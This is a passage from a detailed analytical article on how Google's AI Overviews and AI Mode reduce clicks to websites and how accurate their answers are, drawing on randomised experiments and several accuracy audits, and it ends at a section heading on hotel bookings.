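The test also left out the wait, because participants saw finished pages. The research version often took a minute or two to produce a page, though displaying the page as the model wrote it cut the wait by about half. Half a minute is still long for someone who expects search results almost at once, and Google has given no timings for the version in Search. Newer models may be faster, and they make fewer mistakes. On the main prompts, the share of outputs with errors fell from 29% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to zero with Gemini 3.

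Google has also added practice quizzes to AI Overviews. Verma announced that they are available worldwide in English, with explanations for each answer and versions for standardised tests such as the SAT. Students who photograph a problem with Google Lens, an image search tool, were also due to get an AI Overview that points out mistakes and coaches them through the next step. In July, *Google Adds Image Generation To AI Overviews, Revamps Images* (Southern, 2026) reported that AI Overviews would be able to create images.

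As of August, Google had not said which queries trigger a generated layout or how often one appears. Search Engine Journal first reported that Google expected to finish bringing generative UI to AI Overviews within weeks, but its later analysis found no end date in the announcement, and Verma's post gives none. Search Console counts these layouts together with ordinary AI Overviews, so the owner of a mortgage calculator who loses visitors cannot tell whether Google has built a rival calculator or written a longer answer.

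## How much do AI answers reduce visits to websites?

When Google shows an AI Overview, people click on about 40% fewer organic results than they would on the same page without it. That estimate comes from a randomised experiment in January and February 2026, when AI Overviews normally opened collapsed. Estimates from other studies range from about 5% to about 60%, largely because the studies measured different things. Almost all the click data predates the August changes, and none of these studies compared expanded AI Overviews with collapsed ones.

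### The experiment that hid AI Overviews

The effect of AI Overviews on clicks is hard to isolate because Google decides which searches get one. Someone who asks how many ounces are in a pound may never have planned to visit a website, so a low click rate on such searches is weak evidence that the summary reduced visits. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) avoided this problem by randomly assigning who saw AI Overviews.

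The two researchers, Saharsh Agarwal of the Indian School of Business and Ananya Sen of Carnegie Mellon University, recruited people in the United States through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Participants installed a Chrome extension on their desktop computers. The extension recorded their searches and clicks and, for some participants, changed what Google showed.

The researchers assigned 396 people to a control group that saw Google as usual. The extension removed every AI Overview for another 374 people and moved the rest of the page up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode whenever they searched. Each person took part for two weeks between 7 January and 10 February 2026. The first two groups together made 70,132 searches.

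The 1,065 participants remained from 3,710 people who started the screening survey, according to PPC Land. The researchers turned away people who did not use Google and Chrome as their main search engine and browser, and people with little recent browsing history. They also removed 19 people who were paid to rate search results for Google. The sample therefore represents active desktop searchers better than it represents all Google users, and it excludes searches on phones.

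*AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), the trial's public registration, lists a target of about 1,500 participants. The researchers calculated that 125 people per group would be enough to detect a five-percentage-point change in clicks, so the shortfall in participants matters little for the main result. The registration also fixed the main outcomes in advance, which made it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

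The April draft reported a 38% fall in organic clicks. A June revision changed the figure to 39.8%. *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026), a seminar abstract from July, also gives 39.8%. The later figure is the better one to quote, but the table and arithmetic below use the April draft because it gives the detailed breakdown.

| Measure | AI Overview shown | AI Overview hidden |
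|---|---|---|
| Organic clicks per search, when Google produced an AI Overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| The same, with the AI Overview at the top of the page | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| The same, with the AI Overview lower on the page | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Searches with no organic click, when Google produced an AI Overview | 72% | 54% |
| Sponsored clicks per search, when Google produced an AI Overview | 0.02 | 0.02 |
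| Organic clicks per search, when Google produced no AI Overview | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The last row is a check on the method. Those searches contained nothing for the extension to hide, so the two groups should have behaved alike, and the small difference between them could be due to chance.

Clicks on sponsored results did not change measurably, but they were so rare, at about two per 100 searches, that the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The researchers acknowledge that they measured this outcome less precisely. Clicks within Google, such as opening image results, also changed little.

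### Where on the page the clicks disappear

Almost all of the loss came from AI Overviews at the very top of the page, where Google put more than 80% of them. In that position, they cut organic clicks by almost half. Hiding AI Overviews that appeared further down made no difference to organic clicks.

The experiment did not test whether Google could restore the lost clicks by moving the AI Overview down the page, because Google chose the position and may have based it on the type of search. Searches with a lower AI Overview led to more clicks even when it was hidden (0.69 against 0.60), which suggests that people were looking for something different in those searches.

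The first organic result lost the most clicks. It received 0.12 clicks per search when an AI Overview appeared at the top of the page, compared with 0.23 when the extension hid the overview. The second and third results also lost clicks, but fewer.

The loss of clicks also depended on the type of search. In the June revision, 71% of searches were informational, meaning people wanted to learn something. When an AI Overview appeared on one of these, websites lost an average of 0.26 clicks. The researchers found no clear effect on searches for a particular site or for something to buy, but they had far fewer of these searches and could have missed an effect. The loss was larger among people over 37 and among those who said they were comfortable with AI tools. Gender and race made little difference.

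### From one search to all searches

The 38% applies only to searches with an AI Overview. At the rate in the April draft, 420 of every 1,000 searches would produce one. Each of those would lose an average of 0.23 organic clicks (0.61 − 0.38), for a total loss of about 97 clicks per 1,000 searches. The June figures give about 103.

Without AI Overviews, the same 1,000 searches would have produced about 622 organic clicks: 256 from the 420 searches that now get a summary and 365 from the rest (figures are rounded). Losing 97 of those clicks is a fall of about 16%. This is the more useful figure for Google's organic traffic as a whole, though a site that mostly answers factual questions could lose much more, and a site that people search for by name could lose much less.

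Commentary on the experiment tends to drop this distinction. Radsch (2026) argues in *No Cure Without Evidence?*, an opinion piece for Tech Policy Press, that AI Overviews cut publishers' clicks by 40% and give users nothing in return. The 40% figure is right for searches that show an AI Overview, but it is more than twice the loss across all searches.

The overall loss also depends on how often AI Overviews appear, and estimates of this vary widely. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Pew Research Center found them on 18% of its panel's searches in March 2025. Tech Newsday's *Google searches without clicks reach 68% as AI features expand* reports that the audience research company SparkToro put the share at more than 20% for January to April 2026. Agarwal and Sen found 42% at the start of that period, and BrightEdge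 found 48% in February.

Some of the growth since 2025 is probably real, but differences between samples must explain part of the spread in estimates, since SparkToro collected its data in the same months as Agarwal and Sen. Agarwal and Sen compare their figure with another research team's 67%. That team compiled its own list of queries, whereas real searches include many that need no summary. If each AI Overview means 0.23 fewer clicks, the loss per 1,000 searches is 46 clicks when AI Overviews appear on 20% of searches and 110 when they appear on 48%.

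The newest counts, from late September 2026, cover searches for brand names. Search Engine Journal reported that Ahrefs, a company that sells search marketing tools, found AI Overviews on 83% of such searches on desktop computers in the United States. Chris Long of Nectiv found them for 93 of 100 large brands. Someone who types a company's name often wants that company's site and may click through to it anyway. The experiment found no clear loss on such searches, so AI Overviews on brand searches may reduce website visits less than one would expect from how often they appear.

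### Were the lost visits worth having?

Google mainly defends AI Overviews by arguing that the remaining clicks are more valuable. Liz Reid, who runs Search at Google, called them "higher-quality clicks" in 2025 and said that the people making them showed more intent to buy and stayed longer on the sites. On this account, the lost clicks are mostly ones where people would have opened a page, found it useless and gone straight back.

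If AI Overviews mainly removed pointless visits, participants in the experiment who saw them should have made better visits on average. In the June revision, Agarwal and Sen compared how often people pressed the back button to return to the results, how often they left a site within ten seconds without doing anything else, and how long they stayed. PPC Land reports no meaningful difference on any of the three. When the extension hid AI Overviews, people were about as engaged on the additional visits as on the others.

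This weakens Google's claim but does not fully refute it. In Seufert's podcast *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, Sen said that the data could not show whether visitors later bought anything, and that Google might define quality differently or see effects in a much larger sample. Sen had not seen any data from Google on this. Even if visitors are more likely to buy something, a newspaper that earns money from each page view would gain little.

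At the end of the two weeks, Agarwal and Sen also asked participants to rate Google on a five-point scale. The people who had seen AI Overviews and those who had not gave almost identical ratings, averaging about 4, for overall satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it. More than 95% of both groups had noticed no change in their search pages or were unsure whether there had been one.

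A large benefit from AI Overviews would probably have shown up in those ratings, but a small one might not have. Agarwal told Seufert that someone who saves a few seconds on a search is unlikely to remember it two weeks later. The survey did detect the effect of a bigger change, since the AI Mode group gave much lower ratings.

### What happened in AI Mode

People whom the extension sent to AI Mode clicked on 0.36 outside links per search, compared with 0.52 for the control group across all its searches. They clicked on no outside links in 70% of searches, compared with 60% for the control group. The researchers counted each AI Mode conversation as one search, even if it included several questions. A conversation with several questions had more chances to include a click, so the figures may understate the gap.

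The group also lost many more people than the other two. Some uninstalled the extension. Others added a different one that made Google show its plain page of web links, and the researchers counted them as dropouts once they did. The people who stayed may have liked AI answers more than most and clicked less for that reason. Agarwal and Sen therefore treat the AI Mode results as exploratory.

According to PPC Land, even the participants who stayed rated their satisfaction 1.14 points lower than the control group did, the quality of information 1.15 points lower and the ease of finding it 0.87 points lower. If the least satisfied people had already left, the average for everyone would have been even lower. But the extension forced AI Mode on them for every search, including searches for a site they already knew, and almost nobody chooses to use Google that way.

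In a second experiment with 1,100 participants, Stephanie Wang, Jeffrey Gleason and colleagues found that removing both AI Overviews and AI Mode raised the share of searches that led to an outside website by 8.8 percentage points. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, hiding AI Overviews alone raised it by 10 points. Similar results from two independent teams are better evidence than either result alone. *Examining New Research, "AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals"* (Lazuk, 2026) summarises the second paper, which appeared on 18 August, before the changes at the end of that month.

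The two experiments differ more on AI Mode. Wang and colleagues found that giving people only AI Mode cut the click-through rate by 18.8 percentage points, compared with 10 in Agarwal and Sen's data. The way Agarwal and Sen counted conversations could explain part of the difference, as could participants dropping out of their experiment. The AI Mode condition in the Wang experiment lasted one week, according to *Studie*, an article on the German trade site Dr. Web (Dobler, 2026). During that week, news sites, Reddit and Wikipedia received fewer clicks, and participants' use of rival search engines rose by 11.2 percentage points.

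Few searches were reaching AI Mode when Agarwal and Sen ran their experiment. SparkToro found that only 0.34% of searches moved into it between January and April 2026. This is consistent with Google's count of more than a billion monthly users, because a person who opens AI Mode once in a month counts as a user. Both experiments show what could happen to website traffic if AI Mode replaced the ordinary results page, which it was far from doing by the spring.

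### Why other studies give different numbers

Most other research compares searches that happened to have an AI Overview with searches that did not, or traffic before and after Google introduced the feature. These studies cover more people or longer periods than the experiments, but factors other than AI Overviews can also affect their results.

Chapekis and colleagues used Pew's browsing panel to record the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, including 68,879 distinct Google searches. People clicked on a search result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the AI Overview on 1% of visits to pages that had one. They stopped browsing after 26% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

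Longer searches and questions were more likely to bring up an AI Overview, so the researchers accounted for each query's wording and each person's habits. The difference in clicks remained, but they make no causal claim because wording captures only part of what a person wants. The sorting of pages also contains some error, because the researchers collected the results pages on 10 and 11 April, up to six weeks after the original searches, and Google may have added or dropped AI Overviews in between. PPC Land reports that Google dismissed an earlier publication of the findings as relying on "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset".

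Pew's click rates are far lower than those in the experiment, where 28% of searches with an AI Overview led to an organic click, against 46% with the summary hidden. Pew looked only at the next page a person visited and had to match it to a list of links collected later, which may have missed some clicks. Agarwal and Sen recorded clicks directly, among people they had selected for being active. The relative declines are much closer, at 47% in Pew's study and 39% in the experiment.

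In February 2026, Ahrefs reported that an AI Overview cut clicks to the top-ranked page by 58%, up from 34.5% in its April 2025 study of 300,000 keywords. Ahrefs sells search-ranking tools, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but its figure is plausible for the top-ranked page. In Agarwal and Sen's data, the first result lost 48% of its clicks when an AI Overview appeared above it. The loss for the first result is naturally larger than the average across the page, and the 58% does not apply to a whole website, because most of its pages do not rank first.

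The marketing agency Seer Interactive followed 42 client organisations and found that organic click-through rates on searches with AI Overviews fell by 61% between June 2024 and September 2025. Rates for paid results on the same searches fell by 68%, whereas the experiment found no change in sponsored clicks. Other things also changed during those fifteen months, including the kinds of search that produced an AI Overview and the number of people asking chatbots instead. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of these changes from the effect of AI Overviews.

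*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compares traffic to English Wikipedia articles with traffic to the same articles in German and French, from December 2023 to December 2024. Google made AI Overviews standard in the United States in May 2024, but did not do so in Germany or France that year. About 40% of English Wikipedia's readers are in the United States, while most readers of the German and French editions live in Europe, so the paper uses the uneven launch as a natural experiment.

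Average monthly search visits to the English articles fell by 15.7% after the launch. Visits to the matching German articles also fell, by 10.8%, although German readers mostly had no AI Overviews. From May to December 2024, search visits to the English articles were on average 5.45% lower than if they had followed the German trend, and 4.82% lower than if they had followed the French trend. The researchers attribute the difference to AI Overviews and estimate the loss at about 100 million visits a month.

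The comparison assumes that, without AI Overviews, search visits to the English articles would have changed in the same proportion as visits to the German and French ones. The researchers' checks mostly support this. Visits to the editions moved closely together before May 2024, and the researchers found no effect when they tested a false launch date two months before the real one. A comparison with Japanese over a shorter period gave a much larger fall of 16.53%, but the researchers treat it only as evidence that AI Overviews reduced visits, not of how much, because the Japanese audience is so different.

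The 5% loss is an average over all search visits to English Wikipedia, most of which involved no AI Overview. More than half the readers were outside the United States, some used other search engines, and in 2024 Google showed AI Overviews for only some queries. If the whole loss had fallen on American readers, it would have been about 13% of their search visits. The effect of a single AI Overview must have been larger still, but Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cannot calculate it because they do not know which searches showed one.

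*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), an audit from May, cites the study's older figure, a fall of about 15% in visits to Wikipedia. The study's revision of 27 October replaced that figure with estimates of about 5%.

Some sites, such as Reddit, can also gain from AI answers. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) compares ordinary Reddit communities with adult ones, which Google's AI answers leave out. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan describe research on Reddit that found more comments, and more people writing them, after AI Overviews arrived. They suggest that Reddit benefits because AI Overviews cite it so often, even though it seldom ranks near the top of the organic results. The gain weakened after AI Mode became widely available in August 2025. Comments are a different measure from visits, and few sites are cited as often as Reddit.

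Figures for zero-click searches are the hardest to compare. SparkToro's 68% for early 2026 covers all Google searches, with or without an AI Overview, and counts a click on an advertisement or on Google Maps as a click. Agarwal and Sen counted only organic clicks. The trend is also uncertain. AdExchanger's *The AI Search Reckoning Is Dismantling Open Web Traffic* reports that Semrush, a search software company, found that the zero-click rate for keywords with AI Overviews fell from more than 45% in January 2025 to 38% in October 2025. Seer Interactive has also reported early signs that click rates are recovering.

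People may be learning to look past the summaries. Or Google may have extended AI Overviews to searches on which people were always more likely to click, which would lower the average zero-click rate even if nobody changed their behaviour. Sen told Seufert that the effect in the experiment could shrink as people get used to AI Overviews, or grow if Search becomes more like AI Mode. After the first two weeks, the researchers swapped the control group with the group that had not seen AI Overviews, for the roughly 60% of participants who kept the extension, and got consistent results. This makes it less likely that the effect was only due to novelty, but the experiment lasted weeks rather than years.

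### Google's case that traffic is stable

Google also argues that its AI features have kept the total traffic it sends to websites steady. Nick Fox, a senior Google executive, said in May 2025 that "from our point of view the web is thriving". Total traffic could stay steady despite fewer clicks per search if people search more often. In that case, websites would still receive fewer visits than they would have without AI Overviews.

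Agarwal and Sen found no increase in searches from AI Overviews, but their estimate is imprecise. The control group, which saw the summaries, made about 98 searches per person in two weeks, and the data do not rule out that AI Overviews had raised this number by a fifth. Total clicks are a better test because they include clicks from any additional searches. On searches that produced an AI Overview, the control group made about 16 organic clicks per person over the two weeks, and people who did not see the summaries made 7.6 more. A two-week experiment cannot show whether AI answers attract new users to Google over several years, which would also add to the total clicks it sends to websites.

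Google has also responded by adding links, and the changes it announced in October put more of them inside AI Overviews. On 24 November, Keverenge (2026) reported in *Google gives publishers more visibility in AI Mode* that a "Dive Deeper" section had begun to appear in AI Mode, with prominent blue links, small images and a description of what each article offers. In one example, a search about Anthropic's stock market debut returned an interview with the company's chief executive, an explanation of the fall in its share price, and an article on what very large share offerings mean for the economy.

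The "Dive Deeper" section is poorly placed to win back clicks because readers have to scroll past the whole answer to find it. Agarwal and Sen report that links inside AI Overviews supplied only about 8% of all clicks in the experiment. "Dive Deeper" links may do better because they offer something the answer leaves out, but Google has not published click figures for them.

### What this means for expanded AI Overviews

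The closest thing to traffic evidence from after August is an estimate for one website, which opted out of Google's AI features to find out how many visitors they sent. *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) reported the result on 9 November. The estimate is much higher than the 8% in the experiment, but it covers only that site and doesn't measure how many visits the site loses because AI answers exist. When a site opts out, Google can still answer the search with material from others, so the test only estimates how many visits the site gets from links in AI answers.

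The experiments suggest that expanded AI Overviews will further reduce visits to websites, because the harm was concentrated where the summary was most prominent, and expansion makes it more prominent. Agarwal suggested to Seufert that summaries instead show only a line or two and let people open the rest. He expected that a less prominent summary would draw less attention away from the links, though the researchers had not tested this.

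The effect may also be modest, because many people who wanted the full answer were already clicking "Show more", and people who found what they needed in the opening lines had no reason to visit a website in either layout. An expanded AI Overview also reveals links that the collapsed version hid. In the experiment, people made 0.32 organic clicks per search when an AI Overview was at the top of the page. If searches with expanded Overviews resemble the ones in the experiment, expansion can remove at most 320 clicks per 1,000 of them, and only if people stop clicking entirely.

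The limit is probably lower for dictionaries, since a short definition often answers the whole question and fewer clicks would have been left to lose. Wikipedia is the closest comparison among the sites in these studies, but its 5% figure covers search visits to all kinds of articles in 2024. A dictionary gets a much larger share of its visits from the one type of search that reporters have repeatedly seen expand, so even a small loss per search could noticeably reduce its audience.

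## Do longer AI answers serve searchers better?

Google says that people who saw expanded AI Overviews found Search more helpful and explored further, but it has published no data to support this. Nobody outside the company seems to have compared expanded AI Overviews with collapsed ones. In 2026, several research teams checked the full text of AI Overviews for accuracy and found that the cited pages supported between about 57% and 89% of the statements, depending on the questions and on how strictly the researchers checked.

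### What Google's own tests can measure

Companies usually test a new layout by showing it to a random group of users and comparing them with everyone else. They can count follow-up questions, clicks and repeat searches precisely, but they have to ask users whether the answers were helpful or infer it from what users do. Google says on its help page that it evaluates its AI features with human reviews and user feedback, including ratings from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each AI Overview.

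Searchers' behaviour is a poor guide to their satisfaction when the answer is already on the results page. Someone who opens a link and stays on the site for five minutes has probably found something useful, but someone who reads an AI Overview and leaves may have found the answer or given up. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) addresses this by combining search records with satisfaction scores, using data from a controlled study and a commercial search platform.

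Follow-up questions are just as ambiguous. They can show curiosity, as when someone looks up "ephemeral" and then asks where the word comes from, or they can show that the first answer left out something it should have mentioned, as when someone looks up the normal range for a liver test and then asks whether it applies to a 70-year-old woman. Google would count one follow-up in each case. When Google joined AI Overviews to AI Mode in January, Robby Stein said that asking follow-up questions "makes Search more helpful", as quoted by Search Engine Roundtable. That may be true for the curious person, but a complete first answer would have served the other person better. Google could distinguish the two cases by sampling follow-ups and checking how many ask for missing information, but it has published no such analysis.

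Ratings have a different weakness, because people can only mark an answer down for errors they notice. Someone who believes a false answer may well call it helpful. Even so, hiding AI Overviews barely changed satisfaction in the field experiment on clicks.

### How often the cited pages support an AI Overview

The broadest audit is *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, by Haofei Xu, Umar Iqbal and Jacob Montgomery of Washington University in St. Louis. From 13 March to 21 April 2026, they ran 55,393 searches that were trending on Google in the United States, using a fresh browser each time so that earlier searches would not affect the results. Google returned an AI Overview for 7,583 of them. Their software clicked "Show more", saved the full text and downloaded the cited pages.

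A language model then split each AI Overview into separate factual claims, about 13 on average. It compared each claim with the full text of all the pages cited in that AI Overview. The cited pages supported 89% of the 98,020 claims, and left 11% unsupported:

- For 7.0%, none of the cited pages mentioned the claim. One AI Overview said that tickets for the 2026 Coachella festival were on sale at AXS, a ticket seller that did not appear in any of its sources.
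- For 2.7%, a cited page contradicted the claim. One AI Overview said that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, while its own source explained that the spacecraft would only loop around it.
- For 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed with one another.

Two people rechecked a sample of 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98. But the model missed about 17% of the facts when extracting claims from a sample of AI Overviews.

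The 11% may be too high because the researchers could not read pages on Facebook, YouTube and other social platforms. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the AI Overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5%. Live information also caused false alarms. In the climate category, which was mostly weather searches, only 48% of claims matched their sources, largely because the forecasts had changed by the time the software fetched the pages.

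Unsupported claims were also unevenly spread. 42% of AI Overviews had none, compared with the 22% or so expected if each of 13 claims had an independent 11% chance of being unsupported. In 2.7% of AI Overviews, the sources supported fewer than half the claims. A typical AI Overview is therefore more reliable than the 11% figure suggests, and a small number are much worse.

News and sport made up just over half the searches in the sample, so it is weaker evidence about the everyday questions people ask year-round. The audit also measures whether the AI Overview matches its sources, which can themselves be wrong.

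### A test with known answers

Oumi, an AI startup, tested the accuracy of AI Overviews for The New York Times using 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions that OpenAI compiled. According to The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of the Times article, AI Overviews answered 85% of the questions correctly in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3.

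The sourcing in AI Overviews got worse between October and February. In October, the cited pages failed to fully support 37% of the correct answers, and by February the figure was 56%. Oumi itself reports that the sources supported 67% of individual claims, and that 39% of AI Overviews were both correct and fully supported.

Length affects those two measures differently. Oumi counted an answer as correct if it got the question right, regardless of what else it included. It counted an answer as fully supported only if every claim in it had support, which is harder for a long answer than for a short one. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* gives an example from the Times article in which Google stated Dick Drago's age at death correctly but gave the wrong date of death, which a shorter answer could have left out.

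Google said the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains errors and does not reflect what people search for. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about three percentage points of their scores on Google's own corrected version. That addresses the errors, but not whether the questions reflect what people search for. SimpleQA is deliberately hard, so people probably get fewer wrong answers to ordinary searches. The Times estimated tens of millions of wrong answers an hour by applying the error rate to all Google searches, many of which show no AI Overview.

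Oumi also has a commercial interest, since it promotes tools for building models like the one it used to judge the claims. It checked the models' judgments by hand on only a small sample.

### Health questions

The most recent audit, *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), ran 3,611 health questions through Google on 16–18 September 2026, after the August change. The questions came from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations that OpenAI published with marking schemes by physicians. Google showed an AI Overview for 96.4% of the questions, and these answers averaged 283 words.

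The researchers estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the cited statements they could check, with a margin of error of about 11 points. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. In one case, Google told a parent whose child had bumped their head to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages included that advice.

| Audit | Searches | What the researchers compared each statement with | Share supported |
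|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring Google AI Overviews* | Trending searches, March–April 2026 | Full text of every page the AI Overview cited | 89% |
| Oumi | Hard factual questions, early 2026 | Only the passages that the citation links pointed to | 67% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Health questions, September 2026 | Full text of the pages cited for that statement | About 57% |

Part of the difference comes from the last stage of checking, where Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page in the AI Overview, while Agnoli and colleagues accepted it only from a page attached to the statement being checked. A correct claim with a misplaced citation would pass the first audit and fail the second. The health questions were also more complex than the trending searches. Their length matters little, since restricting the sample to short questions raised the uncorrected support rate only from 47%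 to 50%.

The researchers used the language model GPT-4.1 to grade the answers against the physicians' marking schemes. AI Overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Most of the lost accuracy points also came from missing content. For 2,065 of the questions, physicians had named a specific wrong or harmful claim that an answer should avoid, and 22.2% of the AI Overviews made at least one such claim. One example was advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days.

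AI Overviews did much better on emergencies, directing people to medical care with suitable urgency in 94.9% of the relevant cases. The marking schemes were written for chatbots, whose answers tend to be somewhat longer, which may partly explain the low completeness score.

An answer's accuracy was unrelated to how well its citations supported it, and answers without citations scored about as well as the rest. The researchers suggest that Gemini may rely mostly on what it learned in training, or that Google may add the citations after the model has written the text, but they could not determine which. Links under a health answer are therefore no sign that the answer is right.

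### How good the sources are

Xu and colleagues scored websites from 0 to 1 for credibility, using a published index based on expert and public ratings. The pages that AI Overviews cited averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all the links on the first page of results. Much of the gap comes from social media and video sites, which supplied half the links on the first page but only 14% of the citations.

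People rarely read the whole first page, though. The cited pages scored slightly lower than the top three organic results alone, at 0.736 against 0.753. Agnoli and colleagues found something similar in health, where the top five results did slightly better on four of six quality criteria, such as disclosing funding or having a qualified author. The Cleveland Clinic accounted for 8.0% of the ordinary results but 4.7% of the citations, while WebMD's share rose from 1.4% to 2.0%. AI Overviews therefore draw on better sources than the first page as a whole, but slightly weaker ones than the first few links.

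Xu and colleagues found little relationship between the credibility of the sites that AI Overviews cited and how faithfully the Overviews reported what those sites said, so better sources would not necessarily produce better answers.

### What extra length does to each kind of error

An error in an AI Overview can be harder to catch when the answer is longer. Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died and got an AI Overview stating that there were no credible reports of Hogan's death. According to The Star, Punwasi then saw a Daily Mail headline about the death just beneath the answer. An expanded AI Overview could have pushed that headline off the screen. Longer answers also contain more claims. At the rate found in the audit by Xu and colleagues, a full AI Overview contains an average of 1.4 unsupported claims. But a fuller answer may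 also include a detail or a link that exposes the mistake.

Some false answers match the sources they cite. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, published a blog post about a hot-dog-eating championship he had invented, ranking himself first among tech journalists. Google repeated the claim a day later. An audit that compares answers only with their sources would count Google's answer as well supported. Google said most examples of this kind come from searches that people would not actually make.

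False answers can also have legal consequences. Bonk (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*, reported a ruling against Google in June. Google is challenging it, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026). By late October, two German courts had treated AI answers as the platform's own speech. Forrester (2026), in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, explains that a system can produce a false answer from true facts by mixing up two people or companies.

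A statement can also be true even if its citation doesn't support it. The claim about Coachella tickets may well be correct, since AXS is an established ticket seller, but a reader who opened the sources could not confirm it. Expansion helps by showing more links, but it also gives readers more statements to check, and Chapekis and colleagues found that people rarely clicked any of the first three cited links. Agnoli and colleagues cite research showing that people trust AI answers more when they come with citations, so extra links could increase trust without making the answers more accurate.

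Extra length could help most when an answer leaves out a necessary qualification. In January 2026, The Guardian reported that AI Overviews gave normal ranges for liver blood tests without accounting for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Someone with a worrying result could have concluded that it was fine. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness in answers to 1,508 searches about baby care and pregnancy. Only 11% of the AI Overviews and 7% of the featured snippets, which are short extracts from a single web page, included medical safeguards.

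A collapsed summary has little room for such warnings, so opening it in full should sometimes reveal one that the reader would have missed. But the answers in the September audit were already full-length and still earned barely a fifth of the points for completeness. Longer answers tended to score higher, though the correlation was weak (0.14), so more space helps only if Google's model uses it for the right information.

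The position of a warning matters too. The Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* reports that the disclaimer was missing when people first saw medical advice, and appeared only after a click, below the advice in smaller, lighter type. Google did not deny this. Expansion may show the disclaimer without a click, but it would still come after several paragraphs of advice.

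In *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam (2026) collected results for a week in January on chemtrails and on "15-minute cities", an urban planning idea that some people believe is a plot to control residents. For 15-minute cities, 12.5% of AI Overviews presented false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. Others dismissed the theory but often called it "misinformation" without explaining why. A longer answer could include that explanation, but it could also give more space to the false claims. Google replied that the vast majority of AI Overviews are accurate and that it uses examples like these to improve them.

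### How Google corrects errors

After The Guardian's report, Google removed AI Overviews for two searches about the normal range of liver tests. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* confirmed that neither search still produced a summary. International Business Times UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* reported that slightly reworded searches could still produce one. Google said it does not comment on individual removals but acts when summaries lack context or break its policies.

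Removing AI answers one search at a time works badly because the answers depend so much on wording. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), which covers 14,212 searches, found that AI answers varied more than ordinary results when the researchers repeated a search, changed a few words or switched devices. An error that a journalist reports may therefore be gone the next day, or appear only for people who phrase the question differently.

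Outsiders also cannot count the people harmed by bad answers. Menczer (2026) points out in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that no record of the harm exists outside the platform. The audits show what Google told people, but not who acted on it.

### Travel answers and searchers' preferences

No one seems to have published a test of whether the hotel prices, room availability or fares in AI Mode are correct. The audits described here all covered AI Overviews, and the broadest found only 23 in its 265 travel searches. Those 23 cited a median of 12 sources, more than AI Overviews on any other subject. Their sources scored 0.60 for credibility, below the overall average of 0.73 but above the 0.51 for the other links on the same pages. With so few examples, these figures are weak evidence about travel answers in general.

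Such a test would be difficult for the same reason that the weather searches were. A fare can change after AI Mode displays it, so a researcher would have to record it and the price on the airline's page at almost the same time. The stakes also differ for travellers, who should see a wrong price corrected at the seller's checkout before they pay but may not notice a wrong statement about parking or breakfast until they arrive.

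There is also little evidence on what searchers want, and no public survey from 2026 appears to have asked whether they prefer expanded AI Overviews. Agnoli and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people generally preferred AI answers to traditional search for their speed and clarity. Those findings support offering a summary, but they do not favour a long one, since a reader who values speed might prefer two good sentences and a link.

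### What searchers can do

AI Overviews can't be turned off, so people who don't want them mostly have to rely on the Web filter. The filter also hides other features, such as knowledge panels, and Google's help page describes no way to make it the default. Someone who always wants plain links has to select the filter after every search or install a browser extension, as some participants in the field experiment did.

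The "AI in Search" switch in Search Labs takes people out of Google's experiments with new AI features, but AI Overviews remain because they are no longer an experiment. Scrolling immediately should keep an AI Overview collapsed, but does not remove it.

The Web filter removes the AI text but does not guarantee good sources. In the conspiracy-theory study, the ordinary results for some searches included YouTube videos and Facebook posts that promoted the theories. Google advises people to check important information in more than one place, open the supporting links and ask the question in several ways. Rewording the question helps because the answers are so sensitive to wording, and if two answers disagree, at least one needs checking. People can also report a bad answer with the thumbs-down button, which sends Google their most recent search and its results.

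## Who earns money when answers and bookings stay on Google?

Google has not disclosed whether it charges hotels or travel agencies for rooms booked in AI Mode. Its statements before the launch suggest that it takes no commission for now. Google mainly makes money from travel searches by selling ads. It is steering people towards AI Mode even though Alphabet told investors in October 2026 that AI Mode earns less per query than ordinary Search.

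### How a hotel room found on Google is sold

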